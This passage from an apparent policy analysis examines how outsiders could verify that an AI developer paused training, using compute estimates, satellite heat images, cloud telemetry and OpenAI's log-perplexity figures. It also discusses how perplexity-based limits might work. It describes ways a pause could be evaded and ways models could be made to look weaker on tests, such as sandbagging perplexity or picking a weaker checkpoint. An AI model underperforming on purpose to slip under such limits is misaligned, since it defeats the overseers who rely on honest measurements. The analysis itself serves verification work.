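Serving customers, known as inference, takes up a large share of a developer's chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that inference uses 44 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. On those figures, OpenAI could have stopped all its training and experiments and still kept about 220,000 chips busy. Heat and electricity use at its data centres would therefore have been consistent with a complete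 halt.

A sharp fall in power use on the suspension's announced start date would be better evidence, because keeping valuable chips idle is an expensive way to deceive people. However, the developer could still have moved the work to another site.

Satellite images can show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, so analysts can use them to check a list of sites. The images are much less useful for dating a pause. The two American Landsat satellites, which produce public heat images, together pass over a given site about once every eight days, so an eleven-day halt would give analysts one or two images if the sky were clear. Each heat measurement covers an area about 100 metres across, so analysts could not tell one hall of servers from the next. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement that is less robust than any of their six layers.

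A cloud supplier has much more detail about the machines it rents out. It knows which customer rents which servers, and can usually measure their power draw and the volume of data passing between them. It may also have months of readings from before the pause. If traffic between 5,000 chips fell from the volumes typical of exchanging gradients during training to almost nothing on the announced date, the supplier could report the drop without reading the customer's code or data.

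Contracts usually restrict what suppliers may disclose about customers, and some suppliers have a financial interest in the result. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A verifier should ask for the raw readings as well as the supplier's opinion of them.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

A verifier could look at what the machines produced instead of watching the machines themselves. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, contains years of internal measurements that seem well suited to this. They measure how well the company's models predict text they have not trained on.

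The measurement is called log-perplexity. For each token in the test data, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is

−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. On its main test data, OpenAI reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Its newest models score below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token has risen from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to more than 45 per cent for the newest models.

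*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the 13 models' scores against their release dates and fits two straight lines. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

It would be tempting to look for a pause as a flat stretch in that plot. At the faster rate, eleven days of progress comes to

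0.156 × 11 / 365 ≈ 0.005.

That is a sixteenth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The plot has 13 points spread over about four years, so no two of them show the model just before and just after an eleven-day halt. The release date shows when the company chose to publish a model, which may have finished pretraining months earlier and then spent an unknown time in RL training and safety tests. A halt could delay the release, or it could fit within the time the company had already allowed for tests and leave the date unchanged.

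The figures are even less useful for verifying a pause in RL training, because OpenAI measures log-perplexity on the base model, which is the model after pretraining. The company could run RL training throughout a promised halt without changing the published figures.

Even years of flat scores would not show that pretraining had stopped. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same although they are nearly three years apart. OpenAI was training new models during those years, and its products improved a great deal, mostly through RL and other work after pretraining.

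A longer halt might be visible, because six months at the recent rate would change the score by about 0.08, as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But an outsider would have to know what the rate would have been without the halt. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from the accumulated research all at once. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI doing more of the work. On either account, progress can come in bursts, so past progress is a poor baseline.

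### Sudden improvements as a sign of a breach

The same difficulty affects broader tests of what models can do. A sharp improvement after a pause could come from secret training, but also from research the developer finished beforehand or from better use of a model it already had.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on METR's report about Anthropic, compares scores that METR had plotted for public and internal models. Within each of two pairs, which dprkay takes to be different checkpoints of the same pretrained model, the scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year. Eleven days would be worth roughly 0.9 points, so the choice of checkpoint could hide the effect of the whole pause. dprkay inferred the pairs from their dates, and Anthropic has not confirmed them.

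Analysts also disagree about the causes of much larger changes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on a common index of capabilities roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. It suggests that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale RL training later. Others attribute the acceleration to AI systems that help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several changes arrived within a few months of each other around the time of the earlier acceleration, and one of its four measures showed no acceleration. If experts with years of data cannot agree on why the speed of progress doubled, they are unlikely to identify the cause of one surprising model.

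Outsiders usually test only the models a company releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump with no lasting change of pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out. If a developer broke a pause and released the resulting model months later, it could claim the improvement came from lawful training after the restart.

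It is still reasonable to ask questions when scores jump. A jump would be most persuasive as evidence of training if it came soon after a long pause with a clear scope and the developer could not show which earlier work had produced it.

### Checking the scores, and the proposed limits

OpenAI calculated its own scores on data from its internal codebase. Using internal code keeps the test data out of other companies' training sets, but the public cannot repeat the measurement. If some of the same code got into OpenAI's training data, the score would improve without the model becoming better at predicting new material. Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test data is small.

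A model's average score per token also depends on how its developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model averages 0.90 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If another developer's software divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well averages 1.00. Evaluators can avoid this difference by dividing the total by the number of characters or bytes instead.

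Microsoft AI says its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report. If that is true, OpenAI can share the test with other companies. But Microsoft was reporting on its own model, and it is OpenAI's partner.

These weaknesses would matter more if developers adopted Pachocki's proposal. He wants them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects surprising new abilities to appear as log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI has already described a model at about 0.76. At the rate METR calculated, going from there to 0.70 would take about five months.

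Unlike a suspension, a limit of this kind would let the developer keep training as long as its models stayed above an agreed score. Measuring a model's score is easier than confirming that no training is happening, provided the developer hands over the right model. But according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters reported that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

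A limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives the correct token a probability of zero. An evaluator would notice that trick, but subtler ones may exist.

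Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki acknowledging a further problem. Part of any text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach the floor, smaller changes in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. The same measurement error could then conceal a more serious breach.

A limit on perplexity would also not stop progress from other sources. Ivanov measured 19 publicly downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent) of the rate at which the best publicly downloadable models were improving. If the result applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which he considers far from certain, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A developer could comply with it and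 still release much more capable models.

An outside check could follow Ivanov's method. He used nine datasets of web text, code and other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokens. His result changed little across three mixtures of that data. METR or another evaluator could keep a similar collection secret, take it to the developer and run the base model there. The evaluator would need to choose the checkpoint from a complete list of training runs, because the developer could otherwise withhold a stronger model and offer a weaker one for the test.
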